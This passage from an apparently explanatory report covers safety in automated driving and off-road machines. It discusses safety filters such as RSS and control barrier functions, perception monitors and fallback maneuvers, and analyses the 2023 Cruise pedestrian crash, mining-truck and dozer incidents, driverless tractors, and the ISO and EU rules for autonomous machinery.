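In a modular design, a detector, a tracker, a predictor and a planner each pass a defined result to the next. Each handover loses information. A list of bounding boxes does not show that a pedestrian is looking at a phone, and a person the detector scores just below its threshold is missing from the planner's input. An end-to-end network can keep such weak evidence and learn how much weight to give it. More data improves the whole network, and engineers do not have to write a rule for every kind of junction. The rapid rise in Bench2Drive scores and the poor record of hand-written planners in busy traffic support the end-to-end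 approach.

A system built from separate modules is easier to inspect and repair than a single network. After the Tempe crash, investigators could trace the failure to the discarded tracking history, and engineers could correct that one fault. A single network does not show its intermediate decisions unless its designers add outputs for them, and even then its plan may not take them into account, as happened with UniAD in the simulated emergencies.

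In the NeuroNCAP tests, Ljungbergh and colleagues ran different decision steps on VAD's detections, so the steps can be compared directly. The simple rule brakes whenever something is within 2 seconds ahead. The correction step shifts VAD's planned path away from predicted obstacles. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a crash.

| Decision step | Stationary vehicle | Oncoming vehicle in lane | Crossing vehicle | Average |
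|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD's own plan | 96% | 100% | 82% | 93% |
| Simple braking rule | 6% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| VAD's plan with correction | 29% | 74% | 50% | 51% |

The simple rule did much better than the network when the other vehicle was stationary, but it crashed in every run with an oncoming or crossing vehicle. The learned plan with a correction had the fewest crashes overall, though it crashed in half the runs. The correction moved each point of the path separately and sometimes steered the car into the vehicle it was meant to avoid.

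PlanT 2.0 complicates the choice between modular and end-to-end systems, because it is a separate planning module with perfect input and it still failed like the end-to-end networks. Splitting a system into modules does not protect it if the planner has learned the wrong cue. Explicit logic acting on the detections helped in the NeuroNCAP tests. Designers can add such logic to either architecture, and many do, as rule-based checks on the policy's output.

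Neither side of the argument has evidence from the systems on the road. Companies train commercial policies on far more driving than was used for any of the research models here, and they do not publish results on these benchmarks.

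## Safety checks and fallback maneuvers around learned components

Because a learned policy can perform well on average and still crash, many designers add a safety filter, a separate check that blocks or corrects planned actions that would break a stated safety rule. A filter can work with any policy, and engineers can analyze its few equations far more thoroughly than a large network.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

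*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, proposed a filter called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash. No car can be guaranteed never to be in one, since a car boxed in on a highway cannot escape a neighbor that swerves into it. The RSS rules cover following, cutting in, right of way and limited visibility, and they require a car to avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another.

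The rule against hitting the car ahead sets a minimum gap:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time and then brakes at b or harder. B is the assumed maximum braking of the front car. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

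Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 m while responding and 55.1 m while braking, and the front car needs 25 m to stop. The minimum gap is therefore about 40 m, or two seconds of driving at that speed.

When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond, then must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car following this rule never hits the car ahead, as long as the car ahead brakes no harder than B and does not reverse. The software can calculate a limit for each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest, which keeps the computation small.

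The proof guarantees safety only if its parameters are accurate. The example's calculated minimum gap of 40 m falls to 13 m if both cars brake at 8 m/s². If the front car could stop instantly, the gap would rise to 65 m, too much for normal traffic. If a wet road limits the rear car to 3 m/s², it needs 59 m and can crash if it keeps only 40 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameter values. Luo and colleagues add that how well such fixed rules suit a situation also depends on its geometry and on how road users move.

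### Control barrier functions

RSS tolerates any gap above the minimum and demands firm braking below it. A control barrier function instead limits how fast a car may use up its safety margin. Engineers define a function h of the vehicle's state that is zero or more when the state is safe, and at each step the filter requires:

h(next) ≥ (1 − λ)·h(now)

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the margin the car may use in one step. If h starts at or above zero and every step meets the condition, h never becomes negative. When the policy's command breaks the condition, the filter looks for the closest allowed command, usually by minimizing the squared difference between the two.

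Suppose a car approaches a stopped truck at 15 m/s from 20 m away and can brake at up to 6 m/s². If it braked fully from now on, it would stop with a gap of h = 20 − 15²/12 = 1.25 m. The learned policy asks for an acceleration of 1 m/s², which would reduce h to −0.5 m after 0.1 seconds, and the car could no longer stop in time. A safety filter can prevent this by changing the command so that h shrinks by at most a fraction λ in each 0.1-second step. With λ = 0.5, h has to stay above about 0.63 m, and the closest command that achieves this is braking at about 3.5 m/s². With λ = 0.1, the filter would brake at about 5.5 m/s².

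A poorly chosen h makes the filter useless. If h were the distance to the truck, λ = 0.5 would let that distance halve at every step. The car covers 1.5 m per step, so the filter would first intervene 3 m from the truck, but the car needs almost 19 m to stop. No command within the brakes' limits would then satisfy the condition.

### States from which a crash is unavoidable

Reachability analysis finds in advance every state from which the car cannot be sure of avoiding a crash. The calculation starts with the set of states in which the car is touching something and works backward in time. It adds a state to the set if, for every command the car could give, some behavior of the other road users leads into the set. The set is complete when it stops growing. A safety filter can then leave the learned policy in control until the car reaches the edge of the set.

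At 15 m/s, the car needs 18.75 m to brake to a stop behind the stopped truck. Moving 2 m sideways instead would take 15 m, using the earlier estimate of one second. A crash is therefore unavoidable within 15 m if the next lane is free, or within 18.75 m if it is occupied.

The drawback is the amount of computation. With 100 values for distance and 100 for speed, there are 10,000 states to check. A simple car model has five variables (two for position, plus heading, speed and steering angle), so two cars have ten, which gives 10²⁰ states at 100 values each. Researchers can train a network to approximate the set, but the approximation loses the guarantee.

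A method that needs less computation checks one escape maneuver, such as braking to a stop along the lane, and allows a command only if that escape would still work afterward. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three designs of this kind. One of them, model predictive shielding, replaces an unsafe command with the escape maneuver.

In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) built a control barrier function from the escape maneuver. They tested it on ten poorly trained policies in 60 one-minute simulations, with 16 cars on a roundabout or 12 at an intersection. The table shows the number of runs in which cars reached a state the escape maneuver could not make safe, and how often a filter switched a car to that maneuver.

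| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs with an unsafe state (of 60) | Switches per 1,000 car-steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | Not applicable |
| Best barrier function that looks one step ahead | 0.25 | 60 | Not reported |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 | 65.7 |
| Earlier barrier function with an escape maneuver | 0 | 14 | 3.3 |
| New barrier function with an escape maneuver | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |

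With a filter that looked one step ahead, every collision followed a moment when no available command met the filter's condition. The new filter took 12.6 milliseconds per step, well within the 100 milliseconds available.

Simulated cars with the new filter replaced 1,264 human-driven vehicles in recorded roundabout traffic. They had no collisions and cut the median travel time by 14%, partly by entering in front of cars that human drivers would have waited for. The filter has no right-of-way rule, so it approved any entry that avoided contact, even if a car already on the roundabout had to brake. Xu and colleagues left out recordings with pedestrians and cyclists, and their guarantee assumes that every car runs the filter and broadcasts its position and route.

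Filters can also make driving worse. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that a filtered system may circle endlessly or settle at the wrong point. A car could get stuck in front of an obstacle because the policy keeps commanding it forward and the filter keeps cancelling the command. Abrupt switching can also keep a system from finishing its task. In a robot-arm experiment described in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a filter prevented a spill but also stopped the arm from lifting the bag.

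### Objects that perception never reported

A filter cannot protect a person the perception system does not detect. RSS calculates a gap to each detected object, a barrier function measures margins to those objects, and reachability analysis works backward from collisions with them. If the detector misses a pedestrian, all three can allow the vehicle to drive straight at that person, while their proofs remain valid for the road as the perception system reported it. The weather tests described earlier showed that such misses are common at night.

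Designers can allow for small errors, for example by adding half a meter to every gap if positions are accurate to half a meter. This doesn't help when the detector misses an object entirely. A separate check that brakes for anything solid in the lane avoids relying on the detector's classes. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) describes a factory robot that compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser measures. The paper cautions that rules based directly on raw sensor data can be too conservative for more complex systems. On a road, such a check might brake for steam or spray.

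### Monitoring the learned parts

Run-time monitors check for signs that a network's output is unreliable while the car is driving. One sign is uncertainty, which engineers can estimate by training five versions of a detector and comparing their scores for the same object. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have the same average as five scores of 0.5, but the disagreement suggests that the object is unfamiliar. However, versions trained on the same images tend to miss the same objects, and if all five miss a pedestrian, there is no disagreement to measure.

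An out-of-distribution monitor compares each new frame with the training data, often by measuring how far the network's internal features lie from their usual values. It can react to fog, a faulty camera or an overturned truck. The right response depends on the cause. A backup sensor may help in fog, but if the network has no class for an object, looking again won't identify it, and the car has to respond without knowing what it is. Ferreira and colleagues point out that unfamiliar scenes are often harmless and familiar ones are sometimes dangerous. They recommend judging a monitor by how well it detects wrong predictions.

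Because dangerous errors are rare, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one frame in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, and a monitor catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the other frames. In a million frames, or about 28 hours at ten frames a second, it flags 90 of the 100 dangerous frames and about 10,000 harmless ones. Slowing slightly is therefore a more practical first response than stopping. The pixel-level benchmarks described earlier don't show whether a monitor is good enough, because they count wrongly flagged pixels instead of false alarms per hour.

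Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a margin with a stated success rate. Suppose engineers have 999 recorded predictions of pedestrians' positions and want a margin that covers the error 95% of the time. They sort the errors by size and take the 950th smallest, say 0.8 m. If new cases resemble the recorded ones, the next pedestrian has at least a 95% chance of being within 0.8 m of the predicted position, and a safety filter can keep that much extra distance.

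The 95% guarantee is an average over all cases. A margin that holds 99% of the time by day and 60% at night averages about 95% if one case in ten is at night. The guarantee also fails under distribution shift. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) combines a learned filter with adaptive conformal inference, which widens the margin after errors and narrows it after successes. This restores the average over a long drive but does not prevent the first errors in new conditions. The method also cannot provide a margin around a person the system has not detected.

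### Fallback maneuvers

A fallback maneuver brings a vehicle to a safe state when it cannot continue normally. A Level 4 car needs one because no human is ready to take over. Engineers call this state a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

Stopping in the lane needs the least from a damaged system but can block traffic or cause a rear-end crash. Pulling over avoids both problems but requires working sensors, working steering and a correct map. The robotaxi company Cruise therefore ranked faults by how much the car could still do.

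| State | Remaining ability | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full, with a minor fault | Finish the shift |
| 2 | Full, but a safety system has a fault | Return to base, under stricter limits if needed |
| 3 | Reduced | Pull over and park |
| 4 | Backup driving system only | Slow gradually while steering out of high-risk areas |
| 5 | Main driving system lost | Stop quickly in the lane |

After a collision, a separate protocol determined the response based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The car either made an emergency stop and stayed there or pulled over.

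### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, at about 9:29 p.m., a driverless Cruise car hit a woman whom a human-driven Nissan had just thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. She survived with severe injuries. This timeline draws on Cruise's published investigation (Cruise, 2024), which includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, and on *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

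| Seconds from contact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Woman enters the crosswalk against the signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | Cruise car's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
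| 1.78 | Cruise car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The car accelerated the whole time the woman was crossing its lane because its software predicted that she would have left the lane before it arrived. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. About 4.8 seconds before contact, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan indicated a possible collision, but the planning software checked only for conflicts with the car's own path. An RSS filter that checks each road user separately against the car could also miss a collision between two other road users.

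Exponent calculated that braking would have prevented contact only if the software had requested it at least 0.78 seconds before contact, just as the woman landed in the lane. With the half-second delay assumed in earlier examples, the car would still have hit her, at about 13 mph. At the moment of the Nissan's impact, the car had about 23 m to travel before contact and needed about 8 m to stop under the same assumptions. These distances are hard to reconcile with Exponent's statement that the collision may not have been avoidable even if the software had reacted to that impact. A human driver would probably have hit her, since people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

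After the Nissan hit the woman, the software tracked her only intermittently. It braked because it detected occupied space ahead, without identifying a person. Such a check can catch objects that a detector loses, but here it triggered braking too late.

The dragging had a different cause. The collision software located the impact using the last tracked position of whatever the car had hit. The woman was lying too low for the lidars to detect anything but one raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, which triggered a pullover instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but a mislabeled lane edge on its map led the software to reject the spot. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software never classified or tracked them. The car stopped after 20 feet only because her body caused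 a wheel to slip, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, and concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that after a collision a car should wait for remote staff and should not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath. Waiting blocks traffic, and Cruise had already faced criticism for stalled cars, but a short wait would have caused little disruption here.

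Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the driving software. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and said its updated software would have kept the car stationary. California had suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, after accusing it of not disclosing the dragging. Investigators found that Cruise had tried to show regulators a full video but had connection problems, and that it had not described the dragging in words, although more than 100 employees knew of it. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

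## Tractors, mining trucks and construction machines

Tractors, haul trucks and loaders use the same kinds of sensors, detectors and safety checks as cars, but they mostly work on private land, where the owner can control who comes near them. Many driverless machines rely on this restricted access at least as much as on detection.

### What changes off the road

A field or quarry has no lanes, crosswalks or right-of-way rules to help software predict where people will go. A worker may walk straight toward an excavator, stand beside it to guide the operator or kneel behind it to check a pipe. Some people work within a few meters of a machine all day, so being close to it does not necessarily mean they are in danger.

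Workers who crouch or lie down may be below a sensor's field of view. If the view of a camera mounted 2.5 m above the ground extends to 25 degrees below the horizontal, the head of a standing adult 1.75 m tall stays in view until they are 1.6 m away. Someone lying on the ground drops out of view at nearly 5 m. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025), which reviews safety systems for orchard robots, describes a driverless tractor with blind spots under its forward sensors and to its sides and rear.

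Designers may program a tractor to ignore lidar echoes below a certain height so that it doesn't stop for its own crop. With a 40 cm limit, the software ignores long grass and also a person lying in it. In one experiment covered by the kiwifruit review, grass length affected how well a lidar angled toward the ground detected smaller objects. The review also warns that cameras and lidar can miss people partly hidden by trees, posts, weeds or bins. Dust can look like a solid obstacle in lidar data.

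Loose or sloping ground lengthens the stopping distance. The hardest a vehicle can brake without sliding is roughly:

a = g·(μ·cos θ − sin θ)

Here g is 9.81 m/s², μ is the grip between the tires and the ground, and θ is the downhill angle. The table shows the distance a machine needs to stop from 40 km/h (25 mph) with a half-second delay. The grip values are illustrative, and a heavy truck's brakes may not reach these limits.

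| Ground | Level | 10% downhill slope |
|---|---|---|
| Firm and dry (μ = 0.4) | 21 m | 27 m |
| Wet clay (μ = 0.2) | 37 m | 69 m |

If μ falls to 0.1 on that slope, the truck does not slow down. In March 2019, two driverless trucks lost traction after heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia and collided. One was empty and moving at about 14 km/h, and the other was loaded and moving at 27 km/h, according to *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash*. Nobody was hurt. Earlier detection doesn't help a truck that is already sliding, so the software has to reduce speed when the road gets wet. The trade outlet Fully Loaded reported that the state regulator issued an improvement notice and stressed that operators must verify local conditions.

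Designers handle these conditions by warning the operator, making the machine slow or stop automatically, or removing the operator from the machine and keeping other people away.

### Warning the operator

Warning systems exist partly because an operator cannot see much of the ground around a large machine. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Near collision between haul truck and light vehicle at Maules Creek Mine* (2023) lists many blind spots from the cabs of the trucks involved. The haul truck's operator did not apply the emergency brake. The mine had identified the risk of collisions at intersections but relied on a controlled site, suitable equipment, competent people and safe working practices to prevent them.

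On a wheel loader, a typical warning system has a rear-facing camera above the engine cover. A detector marks the people in each image. Because the camera's height and angle are fixed, software can estimate a person's distance from the point where their feet meet the ground. If that point is inside a set zone, a light and a buzzer alert the operator.

The distance estimate assumes level ground. If the loader's rear wheels drop into a rut and tip it back by 3 degrees, a person 10 m behind a camera 2.5 m high appears to be 12.8 m away. A pile of gravel that hides the person's feet causes a similar error.

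The size of the zone depends on whether the operator or the machine applies the brakes. A loader reversing at 10 km/h that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 5.5 m to stop if the operator takes 1.5 seconds to respond, but only 2.7 m if the machine brakes by itself after half a second. A warning system therefore needs a zone about twice as long, which will contain more people who are in no danger.

### Alarm fatigue

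Alarm fatigue is the tendency to ignore alarms, or respond to them slowly, after many that needed no response. Some of these are false alarms, as when a detector mistakes a barrel for a person. Others are nuisance alarms, in which the detector correctly detects a person who is not in danger or whom the operator already knows about.

Better detection reduces false alarms but not nuisance alarms. A loader's buzzer might sound 80 times a shift as colleagues walk past, with only one alarm in 2,000 for someone the operator has not seen and is about to hit. Even with a perfect detector, that alarm would come about once every 25 shifts, and by then the operator would have learned that the buzzer means a colleague is walking past. In the laboratory study of driving clips described earlier, people also missed more hazards when hazards were rare.

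Designers can reduce nuisance alarms by making the zone smaller, or by sounding the alarm only when the machine is moving toward the person or when software predicts that their paths will cross. Each method can also suppress an alarm that matters. For example, the system may stay silent because it predicts that a worker will walk clear of a loader, but the worker may then stop and kneel in the loader's path.

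### Stopping the machine automatically

Many mines use collision avoidance systems that locate people and vehicles by radio or radar, without having to recognize their appearance. In an open pit, each vehicle can carry a satellite receiver and a radio that broadcasts its position, speed and heading, and workers on foot can carry tags. A computer on each machine uses the messages to calculate the time to collision with nearby vehicles and workers. Radar detects rocks and any vehicles that are not broadcasting. As the time to collision falls, the system first warns the operator, then slows the machine and finally stops it. Slowing the machine before stopping it matters because a loaded truck may slide if it brakes hard on a wet ramp.

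Satellite signals do not reach underground, so some systems there detect miners with magnetic fields. The machine generates a field, and a tag on the miner's belt measures its strength, which falls with roughly the cube of the distance. A 20% error in measured strength therefore changes the estimated distance by only 6% to 8%. A 2015 US rule required proximity detection on most continuous mining machines, which cut coal while miners work on foot nearby.

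A tag works in dust and darkness, and when the wearer is lying down or behind a wall. Tags don't protect a visitor who isn't wearing one or a worker whose tag has a flat battery. If one person in 200 has no working tag, a system that relies on tags alone misses at least 0.5% of people, however good its electronics are. Adding a camera detector helps because it tends to fail in different circumstances, and it can find an untagged visitor in daylight.

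Detection equipment and trucks often come from different manufacturers, so they need a common way to exchange commands. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery*, part 2 of the ISO 21815 series, defines one for earth-moving, mining and road construction machines. It lets an add-on device tell a machine to slow down, stop or stay still over J1939, a standard data network for heavy vehicles. Engineers still have to adapt each device to each machine, because the interface is not meant to be plug-and-play. Part 1 contains general requirements, and BSI's *Earth-moving machinery* notes that the systems it covers are intended to assist the operator.

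In September 2026 the measurement company Hexagon launched a new version of its Vehicle Intervention System, which can act automatically to prevent collisions. Arnoldi (2026), in *Tech company Hexagon launches autonomous vehicle intervention system at global scale*, reports Hexagon's claim that the system helps surface mines prevent collisions. Edstrom (2026), in *Vehicle Intervention System First For Surface Mining*, describes the launch as an extension of an existing product. The launch announcement is not evidence that the system reduces crashes, which would require comparing collisions per operating hour with and without it.

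### A driverless tractor

John Deere announced a driverless tractor for large farms in January 2022. The farmer takes it to a field with a mapped boundary and starts it from a phone. Six pairs of cameras cover all directions, and each pair measures distance by comparing its two views. A neural network classifies every pixel in about a tenth of a second, and the tractor stops if the network finds an obstacle. A second version of the equipment, announced in 2025, has 16 cameras.

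Other companies sell kits for existing tractors. Agco's PTx OutRun can plan and carry out a simple field task with little human input once it has a map, according to *Retrofit PTx OutRun system makes tillage tractors driverless* (Mark, 2026). *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) reports that Kentucky farmer Quint Pottinger now plants 2,000 acres with a driverless kit, a small tractor and an eight-row planter.

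At 10 km/h, a tractor can stop in about 2.7 m under the same assumptions as for the loader. A 12 m wide cultivator behind a 3 m wide tractor extends 4.5 m beyond it on each side, so a person standing 4 m to one side is clear of the tractor but in the path of the cultivator. The software has to check the implement's whole width and the extra ground it covers as it swings through a turn.

A needless stop is much less dangerous in an empty field than on a highway, so designers can set a lower threshold for stopping. Under the rule given for automatic emergency braking, if hitting a person is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the tractor should stop whenever the probability of hitting someone exceeds 0.01%. Few detectors give reliable probabilities that low. In practice, how low the threshold can go depends on how many needless stops the farmer will accept. A tractor that processes ten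 frames a second for 12 hours and stops wrongly once in 100,000 frames makes about four needless stops a day.

Each stop may require someone to look at a picture and decide whether the tractor can continue. After weeks of pictures of weeds and shadows, that person can develop alarm fatigue too. Sending the pictures also requires a data connection. FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (2026) lists poor rural connectivity, high prices and farmers' skepticism as reasons adoption may be slow. Some laws also prevent adoption. California still banned driverless tractors in early 2025, when *CA to revisit ban on driverless tractors* (Hampton, 2025) reported that the state would reconsider the ban.

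### Driverless haul trucks and separated areas

Driverless haul trucks are more established than driverless tractors. *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the Chinese company CiDi has more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines, mostly in China. At the Roy Hill mine in Australia, 78 converted trucks have moved over 500 million tonnes (*Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*, The Construction Index, 2026).

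In a typical system, central software assigns each truck a path on a digital map of the mine, and the truck follows it using satellite positioning. Every other vehicle allowed into the area carries a unit that broadcasts its position. The software sets a safety zone around that vehicle, and trucks stop rather than enter it. Lidar and radar on each truck scan for anything that is not on the map.

The mine also separates people from trucks with gates, signs and banks of earth, and with geofences, which are boundaries defined only in software. The detector then has to handle fewer encounters with people on foot. Separation works only while the software map matches the barriers on the ground and people on site keep to the boundaries.

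That agreement can fail even when people drive all the vehicles. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214* describes a crash in Western Australia in which supervisors in a light vehicle saw an empty haul truck leave a single-lane controlled area and assumed they could go in. They entered without following the entry procedure, and a loaded truck hit them at about 20 km/h as they were leaving.

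### The water cart collision

At another mine in Western Australia, a control-room operator sent a driverless truck around a loop on the night shift so it could line up under an excavator. The loop was on the software's map, but nobody had marked the intersection on the ground. A water cart came the other way as the truck was about to turn. The cart's driver tried to get clear, but the vehicles collided. The collision badly damaged the truck and slightly injured the driver.

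According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the truck detected the water cart but was traveling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time. A better detector might not have helped, since the water cart became a danger only when the truck's path crossed its own. The water cart had a display that could show the truck's path, but the driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. WorkSafe WA also blamed poor procedures for changing roads in the control system.

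### The Wilpinjong dozer

On May 27, 2019, a bulldozer with no operator in its cab reversed into a 120-tonne excavator at Wilpinjong Coal Mine in New South Wales. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) explains how several measures meant to keep the machines apart failed that afternoon.

The dozers worked in numbered strips called slots. An outer geofence raised an alarm when an equipped vehicle crossed it, and an inner one stopped any dozer that tried to leave. The excavator had been inside both boundaries all shift, so neither protected it. Its positioning unit was out of service because of a damaged sensor, and it had never been fitted with the unit that the dozers' control system used. The dozers had cameras, but these sent pictures to a remote operator, and the control system could not locate the excavator.

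The mine also relied on a bank of earth between the excavator and the dozers, but the bank ended at slot 16. The excavator operator thought the dozers had moved elsewhere during the lunch break and could not see them behind excavated material. When the excavator passed the end of the bank at about 1:40 p.m., a dozer was reversing into slot 16. The remote operator, a supervised trainee, was watching three dozers and dealing with a fault on another one.

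The dozer pushed the excavator 1.5 m sideways and hit it several more times while trying to reach its programmed position. The excavator's operator was unhurt but needed help to get out. The dozer stopped about 14 seconds after first contact, because its tracks had been slipping for five seconds and the software treated that as a fault. The Cruise car in San Francisco stopped for a similar reason.

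### The trucks that restarted

A driverless machine that has stopped may not be safe to approach. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes a near miss in which a communications trailer failed and two driverless haul trucks stopped. Staff believed the trucks had lost their connection and could not restart on their own, so the mine sent two operators to drive them away.

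In fact the trucks were still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost communication, and the software was holding the trucks outside those vehicles' safety bubbles. Staff then deactivated the disconnected vehicles. When the last bubble disappeared, the trucks sounded their horns twice and resumed their task, just as the operators were about to climb aboard. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

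The trucks did not detect a person about to board. Each had lights showing its mode, but the operators did not notice that the trucks were paused rather than suspended. WorkSafe WA also suggested that earlier communication faults "may have desensitised" the operators to the danger, a form of alarm fatigue, but it did not measure this effect. In recommendations approved in May 2021, it asked mines to define which states make a truck safe to approach, make those states recognizable in the field, and consider moving trucks by remote control instead of sending someone to board them.

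Mine operators do not always count such events as failures of the automation. Mining Magazine's *Autonomous truck collision at Fortescue's Christmas Creek* reports that after one driverless truck backed into another at the mine in February 2019, Fortescue insisted that its haulage system had not failed. Whether Fortescue was right depends partly on what the system includes. In the water cart, dozer and boarding incidents, investigators found causes in maps, training and communication as well as in the machines' inability to detect someone.

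### Learned detection in fields, mines and building sites

Off-road detectors have much less training data than road detectors. FieldSAFE, published in 2017, contains about two hours of camera, thermal camera, lidar and radar recordings from a tractor mowing grass in Denmark. The obstacles include people, mannequins, rocks and barrels. The NREC person-detection dataset, from Carnegie Mellon University's robotics center, contains about 76,000 labeled images of people in apple and orange orchards, plus 19,000 images without people.

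A draft standard for driverless farm machines used a barrel-shaped object as the obstacle that a machine must detect. In a 2016 experiment, Steen, Christiansen and colleagues trained a network to find that barrel. The network's precision was 99.9% in row crops and 90.8% in grass, but it did not detect people. A machine relying on this network could therefore have passed a test with the barrel and still driven into a worker.

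Recent studies have focused on collecting suitable data. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Underground Miner Detection in Diverse Scenario* (2025) provides thermal images of miners at work and compares several detectors on them, including YOLOv8, YOLO11 and RT-DETR. People stand out less in thermal images where rock or machinery is nearly as warm as skin. The dataset is meant for finding miners in emergencies and does not cover every situation. Good results on it would therefore not show that a moving machine can stop for a miner in time.

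A tower crane's load can endanger people on a building site even while the crane itself stays still. *Learning-based safety lifting monitoring system for cranes on construction sites* (2025) describes a camera and lidar system that detects workers and the load, a prefabricated building module, and triggers a warning automatically. Its dataset has 1,007 pairs of images and lidar frames from 37 lifts. Frames from one lift show the same site, weather and often the same workers, so the number of lifts is a better measure of the data's variety than the number of frames. If a system made no mistakes on 37 independent lifts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 8% per lift, at 95% confidence. Showing that it fails in fewer than one lift in 1,000 would take about 3,000 lifts without a mistake.

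*Bird's-eye view safety monitoring for the construction top under the tower crane* (2025) also identifies deep learning's need for large datasets as a weakness on building sites. Collecting them is hard because the work is dangerous, and staged scenes tend to show alert volunteers standing upright in clean clothing.

As with cars, average precision doesn't show whether a machine detects people in time. A loader that needs 5.5 m to stop can't stop in time for a person first detected at 4 m, although the detection would count as a success. A site manager would learn more from the distance of first detection and the number of false alarms per shift.

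### Standards for farm and earth-moving machines

ISO 18497 covers partially automated, semi-autonomous and autonomous farm machines. Its 2024 edition replaced a single 2018 document with four parts, on machine design, obstacle protection, autonomous operating zones and verification. The committee chose not to use the six SAE driving levels because farm machines combine too many different functions. The part on obstacle protection, *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024), notes that no sensing technology works perfectly in all conditions. It requires designers to consider monitoring, faults and operating limits, and requires both the manufacturer and the operator to know the limitations.

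The document contains general principles and leaves detailed requirements to standards for particular machines. Its section on detection performance is an informative annex, so it is guidance rather than a requirement. The document does not cover forestry, public roads or machines made before its publication in July 2024. As worded, it also appears to exclude systems fitted to tractors already in use by then, so many retrofit kits could fall outside it.

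ISO 17757, first published in 2017, is the equivalent standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines. It covers the supporting systems as well as the machine, which suits haul trucks that depend on maps, radio networks and control rooms. Western Australia published a code of practice for autonomous mining in 2015. The state's chief inspector of mines later told Australia's Mining Monthly that the code was under review because the law and the technology had changed.

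### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive for new machines on January 20, 2027, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation* by BAuA, Germany's federal occupational safety institute. CEMA, the European farm machinery industry's trade group, states in *The new Machinery Regulation is published* that there is no transition period between the two.

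The text published by the Council of the EU lets makers of autonomous mobile machines protect people by running the machine in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around its edge, or by fitting it with devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. The risk assessment may call for both. The control system must also perform its safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives the commands, so a remote operator watching several dozers could not be the only safeguard.

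Enclosure protects people who might wander in, but it does less for those with a reason to be inside, such as the water cart driver and the excavator operator. Risk assessments for shared areas should therefore usually require detection as well.

The regulation requires independent assessment for six categories of product, according to the European Parliament. They include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. It is debatable whether this wording covers an ordinary person detector, because engineers usually train one once and then freeze it before sale. Other devices that detect people are on a less strict list, and manufacturers can assess these themselves if they follow the relevant harmonized standards.

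The EU has taken machinery out of the direct scope of its AI Act. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the European Commission may instead add requirements for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation, and has until August 2028 to do so. The aim is to spare manufacturers overlapping rules.

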